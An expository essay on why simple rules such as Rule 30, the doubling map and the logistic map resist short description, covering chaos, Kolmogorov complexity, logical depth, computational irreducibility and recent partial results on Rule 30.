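# Why simple rules can produce behaviour that people cannot describe: chaos, computational irreducibility and the limits of explaining neural networks

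## What is the difference between knowing a system's rules and describing what it does?

Rule 30 is a one-line instruction for rewriting a row of cells, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. A cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value if the cell itself or its right neighbour holds a 1, and otherwise it copies its left neighbour. If the first row is a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, the next four rows (leaving off the outer 0s) are 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. A few hundred rows, stacked in order, form a widening triangle with some regular stripes down its left side. Most of the rest looks like static, and *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) puts Rule 30 among the rules whose behaviour is unpredictable and seems random.

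The rule and starting row of this system are fully known, chance plays no part, and anyone with squared paper can check any cell. Yet even someone who knows the rule by heart would have to work out the 999 rows before the thousandth to say what it looks like. A person can therefore know a system's complete rule and still be able to say little about what it does.

Mathematicians and physicists have met this puzzle in many places, including the weather. It is now a practical problem with neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots. The engineers who build a network can read every number inside it, but often cannot say why it produced a particular answer. Part of the trouble is that "describe" can mean several quite different things.

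### States, rules and trajectories

A system's *rule* is the fixed instruction that turns its present *state* into the next one. The state is everything about the system that the rule uses at a given moment. Applying the rule repeatedly from a *starting state* produces a sequence of states called a *trajectory*.

In a map on numbers, the state is a single number and the rule is a formula, such as "replace x by 4x(1 − x)". Starting from 0.3, the trajectory runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and so on. With this formula, two almost equal starting numbers soon lead to quite different trajectories, which mathematicians call chaos.

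A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells. At each step, the same rule sets every cell's new value from its neighbours' values. In the simplest family, the elementary cellular automata, a rule is a table that gives a new value, 0 or 1, for each of the eight possible patterns of a cell and its two neighbours, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Rule 30 is the one whose eight entries form the number 30 in binary.

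A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, in which a program measures the network's error on examples, works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. The program repeats these steps many times.

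The input corresponds to the starting state, and the lists that successive layers produce form a trajectory that ends at the last layer. The comparison is approximate because layers usually have their own weights, so the rule changes from step to step.

### Four things a description can be

Rule 158 differs from Rule 30 in only one table entry. A 1 with a 1 on each side becomes 0 under Rule 30 but stays 1 under Rule 158. Yet from a single 1, Rule 158 produces rows with a simple pattern, as Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Even-numbered rows repeat 1110 and end with a 1, while odd-numbered rows begin with 111 and then repeat 0011. Row 1,000 is therefore 1110 repeated five hundred times, followed by a 1. Writing that row directly takes 2,001 symbols, whereas running the rule to reach it takes about a million cell updates.

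A person who asks for a description of a system may want any of four things. The first is a short specification, a few lines from which a machine could reproduce the behaviour. The second is a fast way to predict the behaviour, such as computing the thousandth state with much less work than running a thousand steps. The third is a summary that leaves out individual cells, such as the share of 1s in a row. The fourth is an account a person can follow, which is what many people mean by an explanation. It gives reasons why the system does this and not something else, and the reasons are few and simple enough to hold in mind.

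We have all four for Rule 158, including the coarse summary that three quarters of the cells in a long even-numbered row are 1s, and half of those in a long odd-numbered row. This is unusually lucky, and cases like it can mislead people into thinking that the four always occur together.

Rule 30 and Rule 158 have equally short specifications. Any row of Rule 158 can be written down directly, without computing the rows before it, but Zwirn and Delahaye could see no comparable way to do this for Rule 30. Whether such a shortcut can exist is the question of computational irreducibility.

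People can also predict a system's behaviour without a short specification or an explanation. A reader who has never heard of the moon's pull can find tomorrow's high tide in a printed tide table within seconds, though the table is long and doesn't explain the tides. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for any single finite result is always one that stores the answer and prints it.

Langton's ant moves on an endless grid of white and black squares. On a black square it turns right, paints the square white and steps forward; on a white square it turns left, paints the square black and steps forward. For about 10,000 steps it wanders with no visible order, and after that it repeats one pattern of 104 steps for ever, which carries it off in a straight line. The rules are short, and "it wanders, then it builds a road" is a good coarse summary of what the ant does. Once the road has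 begun, simple arithmetic gives the ant's position even after a trillion steps. But we lack a reason why the road forms. Zwirn classes the road as an observation and argues that a mathematician who had never watched the ant could not say where it ends up without tracing its path step by step.

Even a coarse question about what a system will do can be impossible to answer in general. In the Game of Life, John Conway's cellular automaton of 1970, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell is dead at the next step. No algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question "Will this pattern eventually die out?" for every starting pattern.

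Coin flips show the reverse. Nobody could predict the exact sequence of a million flips, and it almost certainly has no short specification, yet we can easily summarise it and explain why the summary holds. About half the flips will be heads, because the coin favours neither side and chance excesses of heads or tails roughly cancel over many flips.

### The length of a description

That last claim needs a definition of "short". The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Write the object as a string s of 0s and 1s, let U be a universal computer (one that can run any program), and let ℓ(p) stand for the length of a program p in bits. Then

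$$K(s) = \min\{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = s\,\}.$$

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently between 1964 and 1966, according to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). The definition applies to a single string and assumes nothing about the random process, if any, that produced it. This matters because probability alone cannot separate an orderly string from a disorderly one. A fair coin is exactly as likely to land 010101… for a million flips as to produce any other particular sequence of the same length.

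An obvious worry is that the answer depends on the programming language. It does, but only by a constant. Suppose that p is the shortest program for s in Python. Anyone can write, once and for all, a LISP program that runs Python code, and put it in front of p; the result is a LISP program for s. Its extra length is that of the translator, which is the same whatever s may be, and the argument works in the other direction too. So there is a fixed number c such that

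$$|K_{\text{LISP}}(s) - K_{\text{Python}}(s)| \le c \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The constant may be large, as Bédard concedes, and for short strings it can outweigh everything else. For example, one could design a language in which a single command stands for a particular string of a thousand bits. For long strings, the choice of language hardly matters.

No string of n bits has a complexity much above n, because a program can always contain the string and print it. Nearly all strings have a complexity close to n, because there are too few shorter programs to produce them. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵖ programs shorter than n − p bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵖ can be compressed by more than p bits, which for p = 20 is fewer than one in a million.

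No program can compute K for every string. The proof is a version of an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described in twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes that number in nineteen. Suppose some program M did compute K. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, use M to find the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. This second program has to contain M, a few fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to write down. If M is of any ordinary size, the second program is far shorter than a million bits, yet it prints a string that no program that short can produce. (If M is enormous, the same argument works with a number larger than a million.) So M cannot exist. One can show that a string is simple by giving a short program that prints it, but there is no general method for showing that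 a string is not simple.

### The work in a description

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of computing time. By this measure, the millionth row of Rule 30 is simple because the rule, the single starting 1 and the number one million are enough to specify it, even though a computer following those instructions has to update about a trillion cells.

Charles Bennett of IBM Research introduced a companion measure, *logical depth*, in 1988. An object's logical depth is the running time of the shortest, or nearly shortest, program that produces it. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) stresses that the definition uses the shortest program, not the fastest. If it used the fastest, every string's depth would be just the time it takes to print, and the measure would be useless.

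The words "or nearly shortest" are needed because a program a few bits longer than the shortest may run enormously faster. This makes the running time of the very shortest program unstable, as *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) explains. One of Bennett's formal versions therefore sets a margin of d bits and takes the shortest running time among programs that produce the string and cannot themselves be compressed by more than d bits. This condition excludes programs that simply store a compressible string whole and print it.

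Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* turns the same idea into a statistical test. The test runs a universal computer on random bits and considers only the runs that end by printing x. If fewer than one in 2ᵇ of those runs, weighted by their probability, finish within t steps, then x is "t deep with b bits confidence". With b = 20, a proposal that x came about in t steps or fewer relies on a less than one-in-a-million chance. Depth measures internal evidence of a long computation, which has little to do with age. In Bennett's example, an old rock's isotopes may record an immense stretch of time, but the rock is not deep if a computer could reproduce its ageing quickly. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution.

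### A million bits from three sources

We can compare three strings of a million bits each: alternating 0s and 1s, the results of a million coin flips, and the first million binary digits of pi.

| String | A short program for it | Length of that program | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010101… | print "01" 500,000 times | 18 characters of Python, or 144 bits | about a million steps |
| Coin flips | print, followed by the flips themselves | about a million bits | about a million steps |
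| Binary digits of pi | add up a series for pi | under 150 characters of Python, or about 1,000 bits | hundreds of billions of operations on single bits, with a simple series |

The alternating string and the coin flips are at opposite extremes of program length, but both are shallow because in each case a program of nearly minimal length does little more than write its output. The entry for the coin flips holds with overwhelming probability rather than certainty, since random flips can, extremely rarely, form a pattern.

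The digits of pi resemble the coin flips, both to the eye and in a count of frequencies. Bédard imagines a sender, Alice, who wants to transmit the first ten billion decimal digits of pi and looks only at how often each digit occurs. All ten occur about equally often, so she finds nothing to exploit and uses 4 bits for each digit, or 40 billion bits in total. If she had treated the digits as the output of a computation, she could have sent the single line "the first ten billion digits of 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)".

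That line specifies pi exactly, but it is hopeless as a way to compute the digits. After n terms the sum is still off by roughly 1/n, so a million correct bits would take about 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ terms. John Machin's 1706 formula, pi = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), needs a slightly longer program, but each term of its slower series adds more than four correct bits, so fewer than 300,000 terms are enough. The table gives the running time for Machin's formula, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. The margin in Bennett's definition deals with this instability, in which a few extra characters in a program can replace an impossible computation with a modest one.

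The digits of pi are a famous example of a deep sequence, but it is not clear how deep they are. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) calls the binary expansion "not shallow", because any short program for it needs a non-negligible amount of computation. Bennett writes only that the second million digits have "the possibility of being deep". Nobody has proved that they are, and someone might still find a faster program of the same length. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) points out that a computer can produce this example of a deep sequence in polynomial time.

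How much order an observer can find also depends on how much computing time they have. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) splits the information in a random source of strings into a structural part and an unpredictable part, both defined relative to an observer with limited computing time. Coin flips have almost no structural part and a very large unpredictable one, while an alternating pattern has little of either. By the same reasoning, the digits of pi would be unpredictable to an observer who had no stored copy of them and too little time to run any program that computes them.

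Each running time in the table is for one fixed string, but how the work grows with the size of the problem usually matters more. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

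## Does a chaotic trajectory have a short description?

The *doubling map*, written x → 2x mod 1, doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part of the result. Starting from 0.3, the trajectory goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then returns to 0.6. Most starting points never enter such a loop. The reason is easiest to see in binary, where doubling moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal.

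Suppose the starting number is 0.1011001… in binary. Doubling gives 1.011001…, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.011001…. The next two states are 0.11001… and 0.1001…. Each step only deletes the first digit after the point. That digit is 0 when the state lies in the left half of the interval and 1 when it lies in the right half, so recording "left" or "right" at each step amounts to copying out the binary digits of the starting number.

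This also explains the chaos. Two starting values that agree in their first 60 binary digits differ by less than one part in a billion billion. Their trajectories look identical for dozens of steps, but after 60 steps the differing digits have moved to the front, and the trajectories are unrelated from then on.

The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast such gaps grow. If f is the rule, its slope f′(x) is the factor by which one step stretches a tiny gap near x. The exponent is the average logarithm of that factor along a trajectory:

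$$\lambda(x_0) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\ln|f'(x_i)|.$$

The doubling map has slope 2 everywhere except at its jump, so its Lyapunov exponent is λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A small gap δ between two trajectories grows to about δe^{λn} = 2ⁿδ after n steps, until it is as large as the interval allows. *On a generalization of the logistic map* uses a common test, under which a trajectory is chaotic if it stays bounded, does not settle into a cycle and has a positive Lyapunov exponent.

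The doubling map is still easy to compute. The state after n steps is the fractional part of 2ⁿx₀, so one can delete the first n binary digits of x₀ all at once. The trajectory from 1/7 repeats 1/7, 2/7, 4/7. Since a million leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, the state after a million steps is 2/7.

Ordinary software, however, stores only a limited number of digits. It usually uses *double precision*, a 64-bit format that holds a leading 1 and 52 further binary digits. Each step of the doubling map removes a digit and nothing replaces it, so every trajectory reaches 0 and stays there. Li (2018), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, calculated how long this takes. For a random start, the leading 1 is on average in the second place after the point. Another 52 digits follow it, and on average one zero comes after the last 1, so the last 1 is removed after an average of 2 + 52 − 1 = 53 steps.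 The longest possible run, from an extremely small start, is 1,074 steps. Li tested the calculation with 1,000 random starts on the tent map, a closely related map that needs one more step, and found an average of 54.03 steps.

Every step is exact, so rounding is not the cause. The simulation correctly follows a starting number that has only finitely many digits.

### A formula for the logistic map

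The logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) looks quite different from the doubling map, but it is nearly the same system in other coordinates. Write the state as x = sin²θ. Then 1 − x = cos²θ, and

$$4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = (2\sin\theta\cos\theta)^2 = \sin^2(2\theta).$$

One step doubles the angle, so n steps multiply it by 2ⁿ:

$$x_n = \sin^2\!\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right).$$

*Universal functions and exactly solvable chaotic systems* (2008) credits this solution to the mathematicians Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann.

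The formula is a shortcut because it gives any state without computing the ones before it. Applying the rule exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of decimal places doubles at every step. If the starting value is 0.3, the exact 33rd state has 2³³ decimal places, more than eight billion. To get only the first few digits of the thousandth state, a computer can work to about 310 decimal places and either evaluate the formula once or apply the rule a thousand times.

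All this assumes that the starting value is exactly 0.3. If 0.3 is a measurement, the true value may differ from it by, say, 10⁻¹⁰. The formula is still exact, but after n steps it makes an error in the starting value 2ⁿ times larger. The gap between the two trajectories is about 0.0001 after 20 steps and about 0.1 after 30. By step 33 it is 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.86, which is most of the interval, so the trajectory computed from 0.3 no longer follows the true one.

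Measuring the starting value more precisely extends the forecast only slowly. Each additional correct decimal place adds about 3.3 steps, because the error doubles at each step and 2^{3.3} ≈ 10. Predicting the thousandth state would take about 300 correct decimal places, more than any physical measurement has achieved. Weather forecasters also need more accurate initial measurements to predict further ahead.

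The logistic map stretches the gaps between nearby points unevenly. Its slope is 4 − 8x, which is steep near the ends of the interval and zero in the middle. Over a long trajectory, however, the logarithm of the slope's absolute value averages ln 2 for almost every starting point, which gives the same Lyapunov exponent as the doubling map.

Formulas of this sort are rare. In the general logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), *A note on exact solutions of the logistic map* (2020) counts three values of r with known exact solutions, and the online encyclopedia MathWorld gives them as −2, 2 and 4. For r = 2 the solution is

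$$x_n = \tfrac12\left[1-(1-2x_0)^{2^n}\right],$$

and every trajectory that starts strictly between 0 and 1 converges to 1/2. So an exact formula can come with chaos or without it.

### One bit per step

We can now ask how long the shortest description of a trajectory is. Let s_n be the record of the first n steps of the doubling map, one digit for each "left" or "right", and let K(s_n) be its Kolmogorov complexity. A theorem that Brudno (1982), in *Entropy and the complexity of the trajectories of a dynamic system*, proved for a very wide class of systems gives, in this case,

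$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{K(s_n)}{n} = h = 1 \text{ bit} \quad \text{for almost every } x_0.$$

Here h is the system's *entropy*, the average amount of new information per step. Suppose an observer divides the possible states into finitely many regions and records which region the state is in at each step. The entropy is the largest rate of new information that any such division can give. For the doubling map, dividing the interval into halves is enough. Each new digit of a random start is as uncertain as a coin flip, so h is one bit. This equals the Lyapunov exponent, which is ln 2 in natural logarithms and 1 in base 2. Errors double at each step because one unseen digit moves to the front.

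For the doubling map, we can nearly prove the theorem with the counting argument for strings. Fewer than one string in 2ᵖ can be compressed by more than p bits. The first n digits of a random start, s_n, are equally likely to be any string of length n. If we set p = 2 log₂ n, the chance that s_n can be compressed by more than p bits is therefore below 1/n². These chances have a finite sum over all n, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard theorem of probability, implies that with probability one such compression is possible for only finitely many n. Beyond those n, K(s_n) is at least n − 2 log₂ n. It also never rises much above n, so K(s_n)/n tends to 1.

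Brudno's general version is harder. It doesn't even require the rule to be computable, which Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas call seemingly miraculous in *Effective symbolic dynamics, random points, statistical behavior, complexity and entropy* (2008). They explain that it works because the space of states is compact, so an observer with finite precision can distinguish only finitely many regions. They also prove that when the rule and the long-run probabilities are computable, the description rate equals the entropy for every algorithmically random starting point, meaning one whose digits pass every effective statistical test.

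"Almost every" allows infinitely many exceptions, but a start picked uniformly at random has probability zero of being one. One exception is 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary and has a trajectory that alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 for ever. Its digits form the alternating string again, and a program for the first n of them needs little besides the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. The program's length divided by n therefore shrinks to zero as n grows. The trajectory is also periodic, so it fails the usual test for chaos, even though nearby trajectories move away from it at the usual rate.

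A subtler exception is π/4. In *Iterated Maps and the Chaos Phenomenon*, part of his book *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram runs the doubling map from this number. The output looks random, but he points out that it directly copies the starting number's digits. A short program can compute those digits, like those of π, so the trajectory also has a short description.

Any other start whose digits a program can generate is an exception for the same reason. Together these starts have total length zero on the line. There are no more of them than there are programs, so we can list them and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on. The total length of the intervals is at most ε, which can be as small as we like. Nearly all numbers have incompressible digits, yet any start that a person gives as a fraction, a root or some other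 recipe for computing digits is one of the exceptions. Some starts fall in between. If every second digit is 0 and coin flips supply the rest, the rate is half a bit per step.

A typical chaotic trajectory has no short description, even though its rule is short, because the description must also include the starting state, which is long. When Rule 30 starts from a single 1, the starting state adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

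### What one can still say briefly

Although the individual steps resist compression, much else about these systems fits on a line. For almost every start, the logistic map at r = 4 visits different parts of the interval with frequencies given by the density

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}}.$$

*The Schröder functional equation and its relation to the invariant measures* (2009) derives the long-run distribution of states from the same change of coordinates. In the long run the angle is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the share of time spent below x is (2/π) arcsin √x. The trajectory therefore spends about 20% of its time in the lowest tenth of the interval, another 20% in the highest tenth, and only 6% in the middle tenth. A person can know these proportions without being able to predict the thousandth state. Here too r = 4 is an exception, and *Invariant density statistical quantifiers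 and a temperature for the logistic map* (2025) notes that such densities generally have no closed formula and must be calculated numerically.

The periodic trajectories are just as easy to list. A starting point returns to itself after n doublings exactly when its binary digits repeat a block of length n, so it is a fraction k/(2ⁿ − 1). In the logistic map, the same idea gives a cycle of three values, sin²(π/9), sin²(2π/9) and sin²(4π/9), or about 0.117, 0.413 and 0.970. All these cycles are unstable, so the smallest error leads away from them. Jaffe (1992), in *The Logistic Equation*, uses the explicit solution to construct starting points with any chosen behaviour, including a trajectory that looks periodic for 17 periods and then collapses. In the doubling map, one can do the same by choosing the starting point's binary digits.

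A computer usually has to round the multiplications in the logistic map, and rounding keeps putting new digits in the last places. After about 50 steps in double precision, the digits on the screen come from rounding rather than from the digits of the starting value. The usual short description of what the computer has calculated is *shadowing*: a true trajectory with a slightly different start often stays close to the computed one at every step.

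For the doubling map, we can prove this by working backwards. We treat 0 and 1 as the same point and suppose the computer makes an error of at most δ per step. We start with a true state equal to the last computed state, then repeatedly choose the predecessor nearest to the previous computed state. Going back one step halves distances. If the true state is within δ of the computed one at some step, the rounding error adds at most another δ, so at the step before, the distance is at most (δ + δ)/2 = δ. The true trajectory therefore stays within δ of the computed one.

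The argument fails for the logistic map near the middle of its graph, where the curve is flat. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987), in *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?*, therefore used a computer to check one case, with r = 3.8 and a starting value of 0.4. They proved that a true trajectory stays within 10⁻⁸ of the computed one for ten million steps.

Silva, Milani and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)*, claim that this result fails on modern computers. They programmed the rule as (rx)(1 − x) and as r(x(1 − x)), which are mathematically equal but round differently. By step 51 the two computed trajectories were so far apart that at least one had to be more than 10⁻⁸ from the true trajectory starting at 0.4. I think they misunderstand the theorem, which concerns a true trajectory that starts *near* the computed one. Their experiment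 demonstrates chaos well, but it is not evidence against shadowing.

A more serious limitation is that the true trajectory nearby may be very untypical. Lanford (1998), in *Informal Remarks on the Orbit Structure of Discrete Approximations to Chaotic Maps*, illustrates this with the doubling map, whose computed trajectories are exact but all end at 0. He also ran the logistic map in other coordinates, in double precision, from 1,000 random starts. Of these, 890 ended at the fixed point that corresponds to x = 0, where a typical true trajectory never stays. The other 110 ended in one of two cycles, each more than a million steps long. Any simulation with finitely many possible states must eventually repeat itself, but the cycle it reaches can still reflect typical behaviour. For a different map, which multiplies small gaps between points by at least 1.5, the main cycle matched the true density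 almost perfectly.

Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, followed all of the roughly one billion numbers between 0 and 1 that a 32-bit format can represent. After 100 steps of the logistic map, fewer than a million of these numbers were still reachable. They measured error as the average distance probability would have to move to turn the simulated distribution into the true one. Averages over the trajectory were most accurate after 95 steps, with an error of about 0.0005, but in the long run the error rose to 0.097, about two hundred times higher. The density formula does not have this problem, so for this map it is more reliable than the simulation as well as shorter.

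### Are infinitely many digits a fiction?

Brudno's theorem applies to starting numbers with infinitely many digits, but no physical quantity has even a million meaningful digits. Wolfram objects on these grounds to the idea that the doubling map produces randomness. He argues that the only randomness in the output was already in the starting number. Assuming that typical starting numbers have random digits means assuming that numbers in nature are selected purely by their size, which is a mathematical convenience. He also considers a physical version of the map, in which mirrors repeatedly send a beam of light around a circuit, and estimates that microscopic effects would become significant after a few tens of rounds.

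A rough calculation supports that estimate. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, and doubling that width 33 times gives nearly a metre. Digits of the beam's position beyond this point have no clear physical meaning.

But the argument about description length does not need infinitely many digits. There are 2³⁰ possible records of 30 steps, and fewer than one in a thousand can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the record, by the same counting argument. The objection does rule out taking the limit literally in a physical system, where new disturbances soon matter more than the remaining digits of the starting value.

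Those disturbances do not make the record any shorter. Suppose that a small random push, independent of everything before it, follows each doubling. If the starting value is uniformly random, the earlier digits of the record still don't help predict the next one, and each step still adds one bit to the description. The pushes do change where the bits come from. Wolfram's *Three Mechanisms for Randomness* distinguishes between randomness that enters from the environment at every step and randomness that enters once, with the starting value. A long run of the mirror device would involve both.

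The objection is entirely correct for a digital computer, which has finitely many states. A double-precision run of the doubling map has a short description however long it lasts, because its starting value can be written as about 53 binary digits followed by zeros.

### Why chaos is not computational irreducibility

Chaos limits prediction when the starting state isn't known exactly, while computational irreducibility would limit it even if the start were known perfectly. The doubling map is chaotic but has a shortcut, because anyone who has the starting value's binary digits can find the state after a million steps by skipping the first million digits. When Rule 30 starts from a single 1, the start is fully known, and the only difficulty is the computation needed to reach a distant row.

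The logistic map also shows why "there is no formula for step n" is a poor definition of irreducibility. Zwirn objects that the phrase has no precise meaning unless one specifies which operations a formula may use. If only addition and multiplication are allowed, the nth state of the logistic map is a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ in x₀, which is too long to write out even for moderate n. If sines are also allowed, the state can be written in one line. A useful definition therefore has to count the computation required, including that needed to evaluate the formula.

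The two properties also seem to occur together in some cases. Wolfram's book includes two other maps on numbers that are as sensitive to small changes as the doubling map, yet produce seemingly random digits even from very simple starting numbers. Knowing such a starting number exactly removes the uncertainty about the trajectory, but it does not provide a faster way to compute it than applying the map step by step.

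## What is computational irreducibility, and has it been proved of any system?

An astronomer can calculate where two orbiting bodies will be in a thousand years by putting the date into a formula, without following them day by day. In the 1980s Wolfram began to argue that many systems have no such shortcut. In *Computation Theory of Cellular Automata* (1984) he suggested that many questions about the long-run behaviour of cellular automata cannot be answered by any algorithm, and in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) he extended the idea to physics.

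Anyone can find a system's later states by simulating every step. Wolfram argued in 1985 that a predictor can use fewer steps only if it can carry out more sophisticated computations than the system itself. Some physical systems can act as general-purpose computers. A predictor has no such advantage over these, because it is only another computer, so it must simulate every step too. Wolfram calls such systems computationally irreducible.

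The argument conflates two claims. The first is that no single method can quickly predict every run of such a system, and mathematicians have proved versions of this. The second is that a particular run, such as Rule 30 started from a single 1, has no shortcut. Nobody has proved this for Rule 30 or any similar system.

### Rule 30 and Rule 90

Rule 30 fits into one formula:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

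OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. The first eight rows from a single 1 are:

```
row 0          1
row 1         111
row 2        11001
row 3       1101111
row 4      110010001
row 5     11011110111
row 6    1100100001001
row 7   110111100111111
```

The middle cell of row 2, for example, has 1, 1 and 1 above it. The centre and right cells give 1 OR 1 = 1, and combining this with the left cell gives the new value, 1 XOR 1 = 0. From the top, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

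Rule 90 is slightly simpler, since it ignores the centre cell and sets each new cell to left XOR right. Take five neighbouring cells a, b, c, d, e. After one step, b becomes a XOR c and d becomes c XOR e. After a second step, the middle cell is (a XOR c) XOR (c XOR e), which equals a XOR e because the two c's cancel. Two steps of Rule 90 therefore give the same result as one step that uses the cells two away on each side. Four steps give the same result as one step that uses the cells four away, and so on through the powers of two.

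When the first row contains a single 1, these jumps lead to a quick test of whether a given cell in row n is 1. A path from the starting cell to that cell goes down n rows, moving one place left or right each time. If k of the moves go right, the cell is 1 exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has one. One million is 11110100001001000000 in binary, so in row one million the cell is 1 for k = 64 and 0 for k = 1. The test compares at most 20 pairs of digits, whereas computing all the rows takes about a trillion cell updates. Natal and Al-saadi (2025) note in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* that the work is in general proportional to log n.

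Rule 30 can also be written as the remainder when left + centre + right + centre × right is divided by 2. Without the product, this would be Rule 150, which has a shortcut much like Rule 90's. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) finds it remarkable that all the complexity comes from that one term. Applying the rule repeatedly produces products of products, and as far as he can tell, the expressions never simplify in a way that saves work.

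### Three questions about one column

On 1 October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column:

1. Does it stay non-periodic for ever?
2. Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding its nth cell always take an amount of work at least proportional to n?

Wolfram had computed a billion cells of the column and found that it does not become periodic within them. They include 500,025,038 1s and 499,974,962 0s. Flips of a fair coin would produce an imbalance at least this large about one time in nine, so the count is consistent with randomness. Every possible block of 22 digits appears within the first 58,671,803 steps, compared with roughly 65 million expected for random digits. Wolfram also tried statistical tests and neural networks on the column without finding any pattern, and his company's software used Rule 30 for years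 to generate random numbers.

This is good evidence that the column looks random for a billion steps, but weaker evidence that it always will, because some sequences change their behaviour very late. One of Wolfram's examples is an automaton with four cell values whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays constant for at least a million. In a more famous example, a standard formula overestimates the number of primes below n in every case anyone has computed, and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan believed it always would. Mathematicians have now proved that it gives too low a number for some n below 10³¹⁷, although nobody has found such an n. In Rule 30, a boundary separates the regular stripes on the left from the disorder around the centre. Over the first 100,000 steps, this boundary moves away from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per step, with random-looking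 fluctuations. Wolfram doubts that a huge fluctuation will ever carry the stripes across the centre, but he knows of no way to rule it out.

The third question comes closest to irreducibility. Computing the nth cell directly takes a number of updates proportional to n². A "yes" would show that no method needs much less work than n, but a method could still find the billionth cell in about a billion steps instead of about a billion billion. Wolfram concedes that the threshold of n is somewhat arbitrary. He also says that any proof will be hard to find, because nearly all the explicit lower bounds that mathematicians have for particular computations are little more than the time needed to read the input. Here the input is the number n, which has only about log n digits.

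Wolfram does not appear to have awarded any of the three prizes by October 2026.

### What people have proved about Rule 30

Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column can become periodic. Her proof rearranges the rule, new = left XOR (centre OR right), into left = new XOR (centre OR right). Two neighbouring columns therefore determine the column to their left, then the next one, and so on.

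Suppose that two neighbouring columns both repeat with period p from row T onwards. Every column to their left must then do the same. A column more than T + p cells to the left of the centre is still outside the triangle at row T + p, so it has held only 0s for a full period and must hold 0s for ever. But the left edge of the triangle is always a 1 and eventually crosses this column, which is a contradiction. If the two columns are not neighbours, the strip between them has finitely many possible states and a periodic column on each side, so it must become periodic too. There are then two neighbouring periodic columns, and the same contradiction follows.

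With one column the argument stops, because the unknown column on its right could keep supplying new digits.

Condrey's September 2026 preprint, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, rules out the simplest kind of periodicity. It proves that no column ever becomes constant if the starting row contains at least one 1 and only finitely many. For any choice of cells to the right of the centre, exactly one arrangement of the cells on the left keeps the centre at 0 for ever. Unless the whole row is 0, that arrangement has a 1 in every second cell from some point outwards, so the row must contain infinitely many 1s. This also excludes columns that become all 0s later, because a row with finitely many 1s only ever leads to other such rows. In Rule 90, by contrast, a 0 between two 1s stays 0 for ever if all the other cells start at 0. Condrey credits Jen's earlier work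 with excluding Rule 30 columns that end in all 1s. A column that ends by repeating 01 has not been ruled out, so the first prize question remains open.

Another preprint from the same month, Nersissian's *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, concerns diagonals, the lines of cells at a fixed distance from the right edge of the triangle. The values along each diagonal repeat, so part of Rule 30's pattern does have a shortcut. For example, the values seven cells in from the edge repeat every 32 rows, so the value there in row one million is 0, the same as in row 32.

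Nersissian proves that the periods grow without limit. On the mth diagonal, counting the edge as the first, the period is at least one more than m/2 rounded down. This is because the diagonal starts with about m/2 zeros, before the triangle reaches it, and a repeating sequence that isn't all zeros must have a period longer than any run of zeros in it. On the left side, where the stripes are, the proof is harder and gives much slower growth, proportional to log m. Neither result shows whether the centre column becomes periodic, because that column crosses a new diagonal in every row.

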